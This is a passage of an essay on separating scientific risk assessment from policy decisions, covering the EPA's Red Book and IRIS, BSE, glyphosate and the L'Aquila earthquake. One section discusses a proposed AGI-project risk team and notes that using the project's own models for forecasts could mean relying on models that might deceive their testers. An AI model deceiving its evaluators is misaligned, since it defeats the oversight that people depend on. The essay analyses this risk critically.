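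Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, and leave others to act on it. Jeffrey pointed out that many people may use the same finding for different purposes, with different consequences if it is wrong, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. A factory choosing a solvent and a hospital choosing a sterilising gas might need different amounts of evidence, but both could use the same probability.

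Jeffrey's view supports a clear division of labour in which the assessor supplies the probability and the decision-maker supplies the values. Rudner had anticipated part of this view and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has still accepted that 60% is the right number.

Heather Douglas developed this objection in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report, and the probability reflects those choices. They decide whether a borderline growth in a rat's liver is a tumour, how strong a statistical result must be to count, and which model to use for low doses. Each choice makes either false alarms or missed dangers more likely.

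In later work, Douglas distinguished two roles for values in science. Scientists may consider the consequences of error when deciding how much evidence is enough, but they may not treat a wish for a chemical to be safe as evidence that it is safe.

A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the assessor can also report uncertainty about the choices. In the tumour example, an assessor who thinks the straight line is 60% likely to be right, and otherwise expects no harm at this dose, could report an average risk of 0.6 in 100,000. That is useful, but the 60% is itself a judgement, and an assessor cannot spell out every decision about every microscope slide. In practice an assessor can only approximate Jeffrey's ideal, by stating the few choices that change the answer most and what the answer would be under the alternatives. The Red Book asked for something like this in written assessments.

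### How sure a decision-maker needs to be

If an assessor can supply a reasonable probability, a simple formula gives the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a chemical is harmful. If the government restricts a harmless chemical, it bears the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing about a harmful one, it bears the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss compared with having acted. The expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected loss from waiting is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice when:

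p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For a hypothetical dry-cleaning solvent with a good substitute, switching unnecessarily would cost $20 million, and failing to switch if the solvent is harmful would cost $180 million in illness. The threshold is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. For a hypothetical gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment and cannot easily replace, an unnecessary ban would cost $600 million in shortages and delayed operations, and leaving a harmful gas in use would cost $200 million. The threshold is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%.

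If the assessor puts the probability of harm at 40% for both the solvent and the gas, the government should restrict the solvent and leave the gas in use. An assessor who reported only "no proven hazard" would have led officials to the wrong decision on the solvent. If the assessor can only place the probability between 5% and 40%, more research could change the decision on the solvent, because the 10% threshold for restricting it falls within that range. Research could change the decision on the gas only if it raised the estimate far above 40%.

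The formula doesn't determine how to value an illness against a delayed operation, which is a political question. It also covers only two choices, but a government could require better ventilation or filters instead of a ban.

### Ruckelshaus and the later reports

According to the EPA's history of its risk work, its 1976 guidelines for suspected carcinogens already recommended analysing health data separately from economic effects. The Red Book became official practice under William Ruckelshaus, who returned to run the agency in May 1983. His predecessor had resigned amid accusations that officials had mishandled the clean-up of toxic waste and grown too close to industry. Ruckelshaus told the National Academy of Sciences that nothing would destroy public confidence faster than a suspicion that policy had influenced the agency's estimates. In 1984 the EPA published a framework that asked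 assessors to describe the weaknesses of their work and offer plausible alternatives.

Ruckelshaus soon faced a decision that tested the distinction. A copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, released arsenic into the air. The EPA estimated that this caused about four lung cancers a year, and that the best available controls would reduce the number to about one. Eliminating the remaining risk would probably have meant closing the smelter, which employed several hundred people. Ruckelshaus asked the people of Tacoma for their views, and critics accused him of making them choose between their jobs and their neighbours' lives.

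Many residents also wanted to know about arsenic in their gardens and in their children's bodies, whereas the EPA had concentrated on lung cancer from airborne arsenic. The company closed the smelter in 1985, as copper prices fell, before the EPA issued a final rule. Ruckelshaus later compared risk data to a captured spy under torture, because with enough manipulation it can be made to support any conclusion.

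*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Research Council report, addressed the problem that the people of Tacoma had raised. An accurate assessment may be useless if it doesn't answer the questions of the people affected. The report recommended that the people who would use an assessment, and those who would live with the decision, help frame the question at the start and discuss results during the analysis, instead of only commenting on a finished document. This gives interested parties more chances to influence an assessment, so it works only if the record shows who asked for what.

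*Science and Decisions* (2009), another National Research Council report, was partly a response to delays at the EPA, which had been working on some chemicals, such as the solvent trichloroethylene, for decades. It recommended that an agency start with its options for action and ask what it needs to know to choose among them. For example, if a $50,000 filter is worth installing whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the agency can stop studying the risk and install the filter.

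The 2009 report also criticised the practice of assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk for some chemicals and a safe dose for others. Each person may have a dose that their body can handle, but people differ in age, illness and exposure to other chemicals, and some are already at their limit. A small extra dose may therefore harm a few people in a large population. The report recommended that agencies also estimate the risk from chemicals assumed to have a safe dose, rather than only declaring a dose acceptable. In the worked example, officials would have to say how much risk remained at 0.1 milligrams.

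None of these reports recommended a separate organisation for assessment. *Science and Decisions* recommended involving managers in planning an assessment, but with safeguards to prevent them from dictating its results.

### The end of the IRIS programme

The EPA nevertheless partly separated risk assessment from rule-making within its own organisation. It created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 to make its evaluations of toxic chemicals more consistent. IRIS assessments covered the Red Book's first two steps, hazard and dose-response. The offices that regulate air, water, chemicals and waste estimated most exposures themselves and wrote the rules.

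At first these offices also drafted the IRIS entries, and working groups from across the agency agreed on them. In 1996 the EPA moved the drafting to its Office of Research and Development and added outside peer review. According to ProPublica, the agency kept IRIS apart from the offices that write rules to protect its science from industry influence. IRIS eventually produced more than 500 assessments, which American states and foreign governments also used.

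More than a decade ago the National Academies criticised the length, organisation and clarity of the programme's assessments, though a later review found significant progress. Manufacturers objected that its estimates were too cautious. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council told a conference that it was "time to eliminate IRIS once and for all", as Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026) reported.

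By then the Trump administration had largely dismantled it. On 22 September 2025 the EPA began moving the research office's scientists to other parts of the agency, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). A new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions replaced the research office. The new office is part of the EPA administrator's office, and political appointees must approve its new research projects, according to *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the change. The EPA has also not published a report on PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, that IRIS scientists finished in April 2025.

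The EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, completed the change on 27 April 2026 with a memo to senior staff, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He moved hazard and dose-response assessment to the regulatory offices, told them to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS, and encouraged outside users to do the same. The EPA would add a disclaimer to the IRIS website that the values cover only two of the four steps and are not necessarily suitable as legal limits.

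Fotouhi's main argument resembles the Red Book's. Assessors have to make "science policy judgments", such as how large a safety factor to use and which population matters most, and different laws may require different answers. He therefore thinks the offices that apply those laws should make them. He adds that these offices had little or no part in producing IRIS assessments and had to spend extra time reconciling the results with their own legal duties. The 1983 committee had warned that separation would cause such problems.

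But the Red Book combined this argument with common guidelines, written assessments and outside review. Fotouhi's memo lets each office choose its own assumptions and how to publish them, and does not require outside review, although other EPA rules may still require it. In *Adios, IRIS*, a commentary on the memo, Susan Goldhaber thinks the offices may gain flexibility but risk bringing back the inconsistency that the IRIS programme was meant to prevent.

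The legal argument also covers only some of the choices. A law can require an office to protect factory workers or to aim for a risk below 1 in a million, but it cannot settle whether the risk at low doses follows a straight line, because that depends on what the chemical does in the body. Fotouhi nevertheless wants the offices to judge the shape of the dose-response curve as well. If the air and water offices choose different curves for the same chemical, at least one of them will be wrong about its biology.

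Fotouhi's main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment. IRIS scientists concluded in 2016 that it was a more potent cause of cancer than they had thought, and the Biden administration tightened the rules. Fotouhi cites critics who say that the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. But that natural level does not make an additional dose harmless. If risk rises linearly with dose, the extra dose adds to a risk that everyone already has.

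He also cites a March 2026 EPA proposal, according to which two of the scientists' choices made the gas look up to five times as dangerous as it is. They had chosen one model over another and used a cautious upper limit instead of a best estimate. Both choices are on the Red Book's list of inference options. Readers can dispute them because the scientists documented them.

ProPublica reported that Fotouhi had worked as a lawyer for Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. The EPA said he had complied with all his ethical obligations and that any change to a permit or standard would have to go through a public process. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and the EPA, expects polluters to cite the memo whenever they want to resist a rule based on an IRIS number. A group of former EPA officials warned on 8 May, in the Environmental Protection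 Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (2026), that communities would be less protected from pollutants such as lead and arsenic.

Separating IRIS from the regulatory offices gave it little protection from political leaders, because the research office and the regulatory offices answered to the same administrator. As Fotouhi notes, Congress had never authorised the programme by law. A statute would at least have forced the administration to ask Congress before abolishing the programme. The existing assessments remain public, and Fotouhi promised that the programme's unfinished work would also be public.

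The EPA has also stopped providing some information about cancer risk. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reported in August that this year's estimates were missing. People living near polluting factories had used the estimates for decades to hold companies to account.

### A Red Book for a government AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies the Red Book to a hypothetical scenario in which the American government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. One organisation would then build the most powerful models, judge how dangerous they were and decide whether to continue.

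She correctly notes that the Red Book called for a clear distinction between assessment and management but did not recommend separate staff, because the committee feared that would hamper communication. She recommends separate staff anyway, because the stakes would be enormous and officials worried about a foreign rival might talk themselves into accepting a reassuring estimate. Her risk monitoring team would only estimate risk. It would meet weekly with the safety and compliance teams, which partly answers the committee's worry about communication.

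At each checkpoint, such as before training a model or before staff begin to use it, the team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome, including loss of control of the model. A board of technical experts would set the acceptable level of risk and decide whether the project could continue, and the most consequential steps would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to pass a law that would make the board's decisions binding. Low-level technical staff could also halt a training run immediately if they feared imminent danger, but would need approval from more senior people to keep it stopped.

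This arrangement is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, and it has the weakness that Douglas identified. The team would have to choose how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a test result, with far less evidence than toxicologists have about most well-studied chemicals. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there are no established methods for this and that experts disagree widely. A separate team could still follow the Red Book by telling the board its assumptions, so that members could see whether a 1% estimate would become 10% under a different assumption.

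Separate staff would also be easier to silence than a separate organisation. The team would work inside a secret project, under leaders who wanted the project to succeed, and outsiders could not compare its estimates with anyone else's. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the team might use the project's own AI models to help with its forecasts, if the board agrees. The team would then rely on those models to estimate risks that include the models deceiving their testers.

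## Mad cow disease and the food agencies that followed

The American agencies that the Red Book studied existed to protect people. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to protect people who ate beef and also help the farmers who sold it. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, brought those two duties into conflict for ten years. Afterwards, Britain and the European Union reorganised food safety in opposite ways.

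### How a remote risk became safe beef

Government vets identified BSE in November 1986. The disease destroys a cow's brain years after infection, and nobody had a test for it in living animals. By the end of 1987 the ministry's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced it to cattle feed containing meat and bone meal made from the remains of cattle and sheep. Scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, had never been known to harm people, but people can get another disease of this kind, Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which is always fatal.

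In 1988 ministers asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on what BSE meant for animals and people. The group met in June and quickly recommended destroying cattle with symptoms. In their report, published in February 1989, they called the risk to people remote and said cattle would probably prove a "dead-end host", meaning the disease would not spread beyond them. They warned that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. They also advised makers of baby food not to use certain offal, and asked doctors to look out for unusual cases of CJD.

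The warning soon dropped out of ministers' answers to Parliament, as Hansard, its official record, shows. On 10 March 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, summarised the report in a written answer. He kept the warning but changed "extremely serious" to "serious". On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked whether anyone had assessed the danger of eating cattle that were infected but did not yet look ill. The junior minister Donald Thompson replied only that Southwood's group thought BSE "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. He left out the warning and did not answer the question, which mattered because destroying sick cattle did not keep apparently healthy infected ones out of the food supply.

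The government did act on that danger two months later, when MacGregor announced that it would ban brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food. This went further than Southwood's group had recommended. But according to Hansard, he described the ban as "a matter of extreme prudence" against a risk that the scientists regarded as remote. The slaughterhouse workers who had to cut out the spinal cords could easily conclude that a little carelessness would not matter.

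In May 1990 news broke that a cat had died of a spongiform disease, so the infection might cross between species after all. MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. The government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said British beef was safe for everyone to eat. Acheson's successor, Kenneth Calman, gave a similar assurance in 1993. In 1995 inspectors found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

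On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that doctors had found a new form of CJD in ten young people. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. A week later the EU banned exports of British beef. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

Southwood's group had described how likely the harm was and how bad it would be, but ministers came to repeat only the likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary offal ban would have cost £50 million and a missed human epidemic £10 billion. By the formula for acting under uncertainty, the ban was worthwhile if the chance of infection exceeded 50 ÷ 10,050, or about 0.5%. Most people would call a 1% chance remote, but it would have justified the ban and strict enforcement.

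### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A new government set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000. Phillips concluded that the previous government "did not lie to the public about BSE". He found that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. He called their campaign of reassurance a mistake, and said the public felt betrayed when the truth came out in 1996.

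He criticised the secrecy of the first months. In the first half of 1987 the ministry's veterinary service stopped its staff from releasing information about the disease, partly out of concern for exports. That slowed the collection of evidence, since farmers and private vets could not report a disease they had never heard of. The ministry did not seek the Department of Health's help until March 1988, sixteen months after identifying BSE.

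Phillips also found that the government had misused its advisers. For years officials cited the Southwood report as if it had established that beef was safe, although it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. He also faulted the scientists for not explaining why babies, but not older children, needed protection from offal. He wanted advisory committees to publish their advice with their reasons and uncertainties. He argued that departments should keep enough in-house expertise to question the advice, and should not hand policy decisions to a committee.

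Phillips found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, contrary to its reputation. Southwood disagreed in *'Too secret...too late'*, judging the ministry "too optimistic and too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry". He also blamed it for reading scientific advice over-optimistically. Southwood had an interest in blaming the ministry, because his report would be less at fault if the ministry had distorted it. But both judgements can be right, because officials who spend their careers helping an industry may interpret every doubt in its favour without a policy of doing so.

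### Missing science and mixed duties

Much of the harm would probably have happened under any arrangement. Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that about 450,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply before the end of 1989, and about 280,000 more by the end of 1995. Many of the first group had gone to slaughter before anyone knew what caused the disease. Nobody could have known in 1989 whether BSE infected people, because the first human victims had no symptoms yet. The comparison with scrapie was a reasonable starting point, though Phillips later doubted that BSE came from scrapie.

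The feed ban also leaked, partly because of a gap in scientific knowledge. Mills still made pig and poultry feed containing cattle remains, and traces got into cattle feed made on the same machinery. Officials assumed that a cow would have to eat a good deal of infected material to fall ill, but an experiment later showed that a single gram of infected brain was enough. They could have ordered the experiment sooner, but they did not know the result when they wrote the rules.

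The secrecy of 1987 had a different cause. The ministry was responsible for beef exports, so it had a reason to keep a cattle disease quiet. A food agency with no duty to exporters would not have had that reason. The ministry's double role also made its later reassurances hard to believe, even when officials meant them.

Separating farming from health would not have been enough on its own. Acheson and Calman worked for the Department of Health, where they assessed and communicated risk and had no farmers to protect. Both still told the public that beef was safe and left out the uncertainty, because they also feared that people would panic. Anyone with the job of calming the public may be tempted to drop a caveat.

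### Two opposite remedies

The EU put risk assessment and decision-making in separate organisations. Until 1997 the Commission's agriculture department had run the scientific committees that advised on BSE, and a European Parliament inquiry accused the Commission of putting the beef market ahead of health. In a 2000 white paper on food safety, the Commission proposed an independent authority to assess risks. It refused to give the authority the power to decide. The Commission said that giving this power to unelected experts would weaken democratic accountability and that the EU's treaties did not allow it. The resulting legislation, summarised by the University of Reading, set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 as the EU's risk assessment body for food.

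The law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (EUR-Lex, 2002), defines risk assessment by the same four steps as the Red Book, with slightly different names. It makes risk management a separate process, in which officials must consult the people affected. Officials must also consider EFSA's opinions and "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration", and may take provisional precautions where scientists have identified a possible harm but remain uncertain. The Commission and the member states can therefore lawfully restrict a food that EFSA considers low-risk, if they can justify it.

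Article 40 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* requires EFSA to communicate on its own initiative about the risks it studies, while the Commission explains its own decisions. EFSA must publish its opinions, including the views of scientists who disagree, so anyone can check whether an official has dropped a caveat from one. The regulation also requires EFSA, the Commission and the member states to work together to keep assessment, management and communication coherent.

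Britain instead combined the tasks in a new organisation at a distance from ministers. The nutritionist Philip James proposed the design in a report that the government released for consultation in May 1997. Parliament passed the *Food Standards Act* in November 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. An announcement on the University of Reading's website said the agency would work "at arm's length from Ministers". According to the Act's official notes, the agency is responsible for developing food policy and advising ministers and consumers. Under section 7 of the Act, it must aim to keep the public adequately informed about matters that significantly affect their ability to make informed decisions about food.

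Ministers still make the regulations. Section 19 protects the agency by letting it publish its advice "in such manner as it thinks fit", within limits such as confidentiality. According to the notes on that section, ministers need not accept its advice to them, but the right to publish that advice is an important factor in the agency's influence and independence. Britain's AI Security Institute also gives ministers advice they need not accept, but it has no equivalent right to publish.

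The agency used this freedom in a dispute about BSE. Since 1996 Britain had kept cattle over thirty months old out of the food supply. In July 2003 the agency advised replacing that rule with testing, because the risk had become so small. Ministers did not accept the advice until December 2004, and the change took effect in November 2005. Ministers were more cautious than the agency this time, and because the advice was public, people could see that ministers were responsible for the delay.

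The two bodies can treat the same evidence differently, as they did with food colourings. In 2007 researchers at the University of Southampton, working for the Food Standards Agency, reported that mixtures of artificial colours and a preservative made some children slightly more hyperactive. EFSA examined the study in March 2008 and found limited evidence of a small effect. It saw no basis for changing the safe daily intake of any one colour, since the children had eaten mixtures. In April the British agency weighed the same uncertainty and recommended that companies phase out six colours, because they had no benefit except appearance. EU legislators then required a warning label on foods containing them, from July 2010.

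EFSA assessed the evidence and the British agency advised on what to do, so their statements did not contradict each other. The British advice was more useful to a parent in a supermarket, but it rested on a judgement that bright sweets are not worth even a small, doubtful risk. EFSA left that judgement to politicians, who reached much the same view a few months later.

Another weakness of the British design is that ministers can take subjects away from the agency. In 2010 a new government moved nutrition policy in England from the agency to the Department of Health, and some labelling work to the environment department. The agency kept its right to publish advice, but on fewer subjects. Ministers later narrowed the AI Security Institute's remit in much the same way.

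### One weedkiller, two findings

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. The disagreement mattered immediately because the EU was deciding whether to renew glyphosate's approval.

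The usual explanation is that IARC assesses hazards and EFSA assesses risks. EU food law defines a hazard as something "with the potential to cause an adverse health effect", while a risk also depends on how likely and how severe the effect is. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. It puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco because the evidence that they cause cancer is similarly strong, though it has cited estimates that processed meat causes about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, against about a million from tobacco.

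The difference between hazard and risk does explain some of the confusion. In May 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. That is compatible with IARC's finding, because a chemical can cause cancer at high doses and still do no measurable harm at the level left in bread.

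But that explanation does not apply to EFSA's conclusion, which was also about hazard. The two bodies disagreed, for several reasons, about whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

IARC relied on publicly available research. EFSA also had manufacturers' unpublished studies, which gave it more data, but outsiders could not check them. IARC considered the products that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals, whereas EFSA's conclusion was about pure glyphosate, because EU law approves the active ingredient and leaves products to the member states. Some studies of farm workers linked the products to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. IARC called this evidence limited, and EFSA called it very limited and inconclusive.

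IARC and EFSA also interpreted the same mouse study differently. In the 1993 study, groups of 50 male mice received 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. Four mice in the top-dose group developed a rare cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did. In a test of whether tumours rise with dose across all four groups, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance alone is below 1 in 1,000. In a test comparing only the top-dose group with the untreated one, the probability is about 6%, above the customary 5% limit for statistical significance. IARC relied on the first test, while EFSA gave weight to the lack of a significant result in the second.

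Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had advised IARC's experts, and more than 90 other scientists protested to the Commission. They pointed out that international testing guidelines treat a significant result on either test as enough to rule out chance. EFSA had other grounds for its view. The tumours appeared only at very high doses and not consistently in other studies. The 1,000-milligram dose is 2,000 times the daily intake that EFSA considered safe for people. If researchers check 20 kinds of tumour in each of five studies, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, they should expect about five false alarms.

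Both sides had scientifically defensible ways to weigh a few tumours in a few mice. But EU pesticide law generally forbids approving a substance that the EU classifies as a known or presumed human carcinogen, whatever its benefits for farmers. A statistical judgement about four mice could therefore come close to settling the political question of whether to approve the substance.

The European Chemicals Agency, which handles classification, found in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the agency has kept to that view after reviewing a study that suggested glyphosate causes cancer at doses below those regulators consider safe.

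### Who decided on glyphosate

Separating risk assessment from decision-making was supposed to let politicians take responsibility for the decision. To approve a pesticide, the European Commission needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. In 2016 the states could not produce a majority for or against renewing the approval of glyphosate, so the Commission extended the existing one. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that governments were forcing the Commission to make a decision they would not make themselves. In November 2017 the states agreed to a five-year renewal, after Germany's agriculture minister voted in favour against the wishes of the environment minister.

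EFSA's next assessment, in July 2023, found no "critical areas of concern", a term EFSA uses for a problem that affects every proposed use of a substance. It did find a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. It also listed gaps in the data, including on consumers' diets, and could not reach a firm conclusion on biodiversity. If the definition had required a problem in only half the proposed uses, EFSA would have reported a critical area of concern from the same findings.

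The states deadlocked again in two votes that autumn. France, Germany and Italy, which have about 47% of the EU's population, abstained in the second, so the other 24 could not have reached the required 65% even if they had all voted yes. On 28 November the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033. It banned spraying to dry out crops before harvest, capped the amount farmers may use and asked member states to pay attention to the effects on biodiversity.

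Because the published finding came from EFSA and the decision from the Commission, a reader can see that the cap and the ban on pre-harvest spraying were the Commission's own choices. The separation also let governments refuse to vote for renewal without attacking EFSA's scientists. But by abstaining, they could avoid saying how much harm to wildlife is acceptable in return for cheaper weeding. The Commission justified renewal largely by pointing to EFSA's conclusion, though EFSA had not judged that trade-off either.

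The dispute has since moved to the courts. Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) reported at the end of October that the French campaign group and its allies were still waiting for the EU's General Court to rule on their challenge to glyphosate's 2023 renewal. They argue that the Commission overlooked the studies behind IARC's classification. The court must therefore consider the same argument about evidence that separating risk assessment from decision-making was meant to settle before the vote.

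A second case, brought by the German bee-protection foundation Aurelia, concerned the Commission's conduct as decision-maker. In February 2025 the General Court held that the Commission may not extend pesticide approvals automatically when an assessment runs late. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) announced on 16 September that the foundation was suing again because the Commission had refused to carry out the judgment. That is one litigant's account, but late assessments do matter. Glyphosate stayed on sale for an extra year while EFSA finished its work, and no official had to defend a decision to keep it there.

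A proposal to approve pesticides without a time limit would make reassessment less frequent. Most EU member states opposed it but want to loosen some other rules, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* (2026) reported. Britain, now outside the EU, is running its own review of glyphosate. On 3 December 2026 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) opened a 60-day consultation on its draft assessment and extended glyphosate's approval to 29 December 2027 (HSE, *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain*, 2026). The HSE also asked how a food and farming agreement between Britain and the EU affects the scientific assessment.

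### Policy choices inside the assessment

Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, who study science policy, have argued for years that assigning risk assessment and decision-making to separate institutions leaves policy judgements hidden in the assessors' work. Their main example, in *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), is the Southwood report. By their account, Southwood later acknowledged that his group had thought the ministry would never accept a wider ban on offal. If so, the scientists had weighed what was politically possible before they wrote, and ministers then presented the result as science, so outsiders could not tell that the advice already contained a compromise.

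Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say that such choices come before, during and after the scientific work. Somebody decides which harms to study, whether to assess pure glyphosate or the product as sold, whether unpublished studies count, and how much evidence is enough. These choices resemble the Red Book's inference options, but they also include the question the assessor starts with. A separate assessor makes them out of sight of voters, and critics who dislike the outcome then accuse the scientists who made them of bias.

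They propose that politicians make these choices openly and in advance, after public debate. The Codex Alimentarius, the UN body that writes food standards, has asked for something like this since 2003, which it calls risk assessment policy. For instance, a government might instruct its assessor to test products as well as active ingredients, and to count a tumour result as positive if either statistical test is significant. Voters would then know that politicians were responsible for the rule. But politicians could write the rules to get the answer they want, as the ministry's critics feared in the 1980s. Using the same rules for every chemical, as the Red Book also recommended, would make that harder.

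The glyphosate case also showed how much a separate assessor may depend on the industry. Germany's risk assessment institute prepared the draft that EFSA reviewed in 2015. In a 2019 report for members of the European Parliament, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher found that about half of the text in the draft's chapters on published health studies matched the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that assessors normally adopt an applicant's wording when they have checked it and agree, but readers had no way to know whether the assessors had checked it.

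More than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative calling for a ban on glyphosate and for changes to the way the EU approves pesticides. In December 2017 the Commission refused the ban but promised to open up the assessments. In March 2019 the General Court ruled that EFSA had to release manufacturers' studies of glyphosate's toxicity. The EU adopted its transparency regulation three months later, and it has applied since March 2021. Its main changes are:

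- EFSA publishes the studies that support an application early on, apart from confidential parts, so that other scientists can check them.
- Companies and laboratories must tell EFSA about a study when they commission it, so that a company cannot quietly drop one with a bad result.
- EFSA consults the public on the studies submitted, and on the ones a company plans for a renewal.
- The Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify disputed evidence.

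The glyphosate application came in before March 2021, so the 2023 assessment did not have to follow most of these rules.

The regulation also added principles on risk communication. Under Article 8b of the current text, authorities must give transparent information at every stage, starting with "the framing of requests for scientific advice". They must also explain how they reached a decision and which factors they considered. This answers part of van Zwanenberg and Millstone's criticism, since policy often begins with the question that the Commission puts to EFSA. However, the article requires officials only to explain the question and gives outsiders no right to change it. It also does not require a government that abstains to explain why.

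## The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009

EU food law now requires officials to explain the questions they put to scientists. In 2009, the day before a scientific panel met in the Italian city of L'Aquila, the head of the national civil protection agency said in a phone call what the panel would conclude. A week after the call, an earthquake killed 309 people, and Italian courts spent years deciding who was to blame for what the public had been told.

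Formally, Italy divided the work much as the Red Book advised. The Department of Civil Protection prepares for and responds to disasters. The Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientists and engineers, advises the department on hazards. The National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV) runs the instruments.

### The week before the earthquake

Small tremors began around L'Aquila in October 2008. The prosecutor later counted 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March, according to *At Fault?*, Hall's (2011) account of the case in *Nature*. Seismologists call such a cluster, with no single dominant shock, a swarm.

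Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who lived in the city, had built four detectors for radon, a gas that seeps out of rock. He believed that radon levels change in the 24 hours before an earthquake, and his predictions spread through journalists and mobile phones. After the disaster, the department appointed an international commission. In its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) found that at least two of the predictions were false alarms. They found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake.

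Giuliani says that on 30 March civil protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and forbade him to make public statements. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 tremor shook the city. The mayor, Massimo Cialente, closed a primary school and evacuated several public buildings.

Guido Bertolaso, who ran the Department of Civil Protection, called the Major Risks Commission, which normally met in Rome, to L'Aquila for the next day. The department said in a press release that the meeting would give citizens all the information scientists had about the tremors. In a telephone call to a regional official, however, Bertolaso called the meeting "a media operation" to silence the alarmists and calm people down. He said the experts would tell people that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy. Police recorded the call during an unrelated corruption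 inquiry, and it became public in 2012.

The scientists met for about an hour on the evening of 31 March, in front of nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head and a hydraulic engineer, had already recorded a television interview. The two accounts differed on every point that mattered to residents:

| Question | The scientists in the meeting | De Bernardinis on television |
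|---|---|---|
| Could a large earthquake follow? | One like that of 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but they could not totally exclude it | The situation was "certainly normal" and posed "no danger" |
| Do many small tremors help? | The minutes do not mention the idea | Yes, the situation was "favourable" because of the continuous discharge of energy |
| What should people do? | They hardly discussed it | When a journalist suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended the local Montepulciano |

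After the meeting, De Bernardinis held a press conference with the mayor, a regional official and one of the scientists, Franco Barberi. Enzo Boschi, then president of INGV, said he was not invited and learned of it only after returning to Rome. The commission did not issue its usual formal statement, and according to Boschi nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake. Residents therefore had no written account from the commission to compare with the television interview.

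De Bernardinis's lawyer said his client had only repeated what scientists told him. The department may have got the idea that small tremors reduce the danger by releasing energy from someone earlier, since Bertolaso had used it the day before. But two of the scientists at the meeting, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with it. An earthquake one unit higher in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so it would take about a thousand magnitude 4 tremors to release as much as one of magnitude 6. The strongest tremor before the meeting was magnitude 4.1, and most were far weaker.

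### A much higher chance that was still low

A tremor makes further earthquakes nearby more likely, because it changes the stress on the surrounding faults. Most of these earthquakes are small. Over the long run, an active fault system produces about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. A sequence with a hundred magnitude 2 tremors would therefore have, very roughly, a 1% chance of including a magnitude 6 earthquake.

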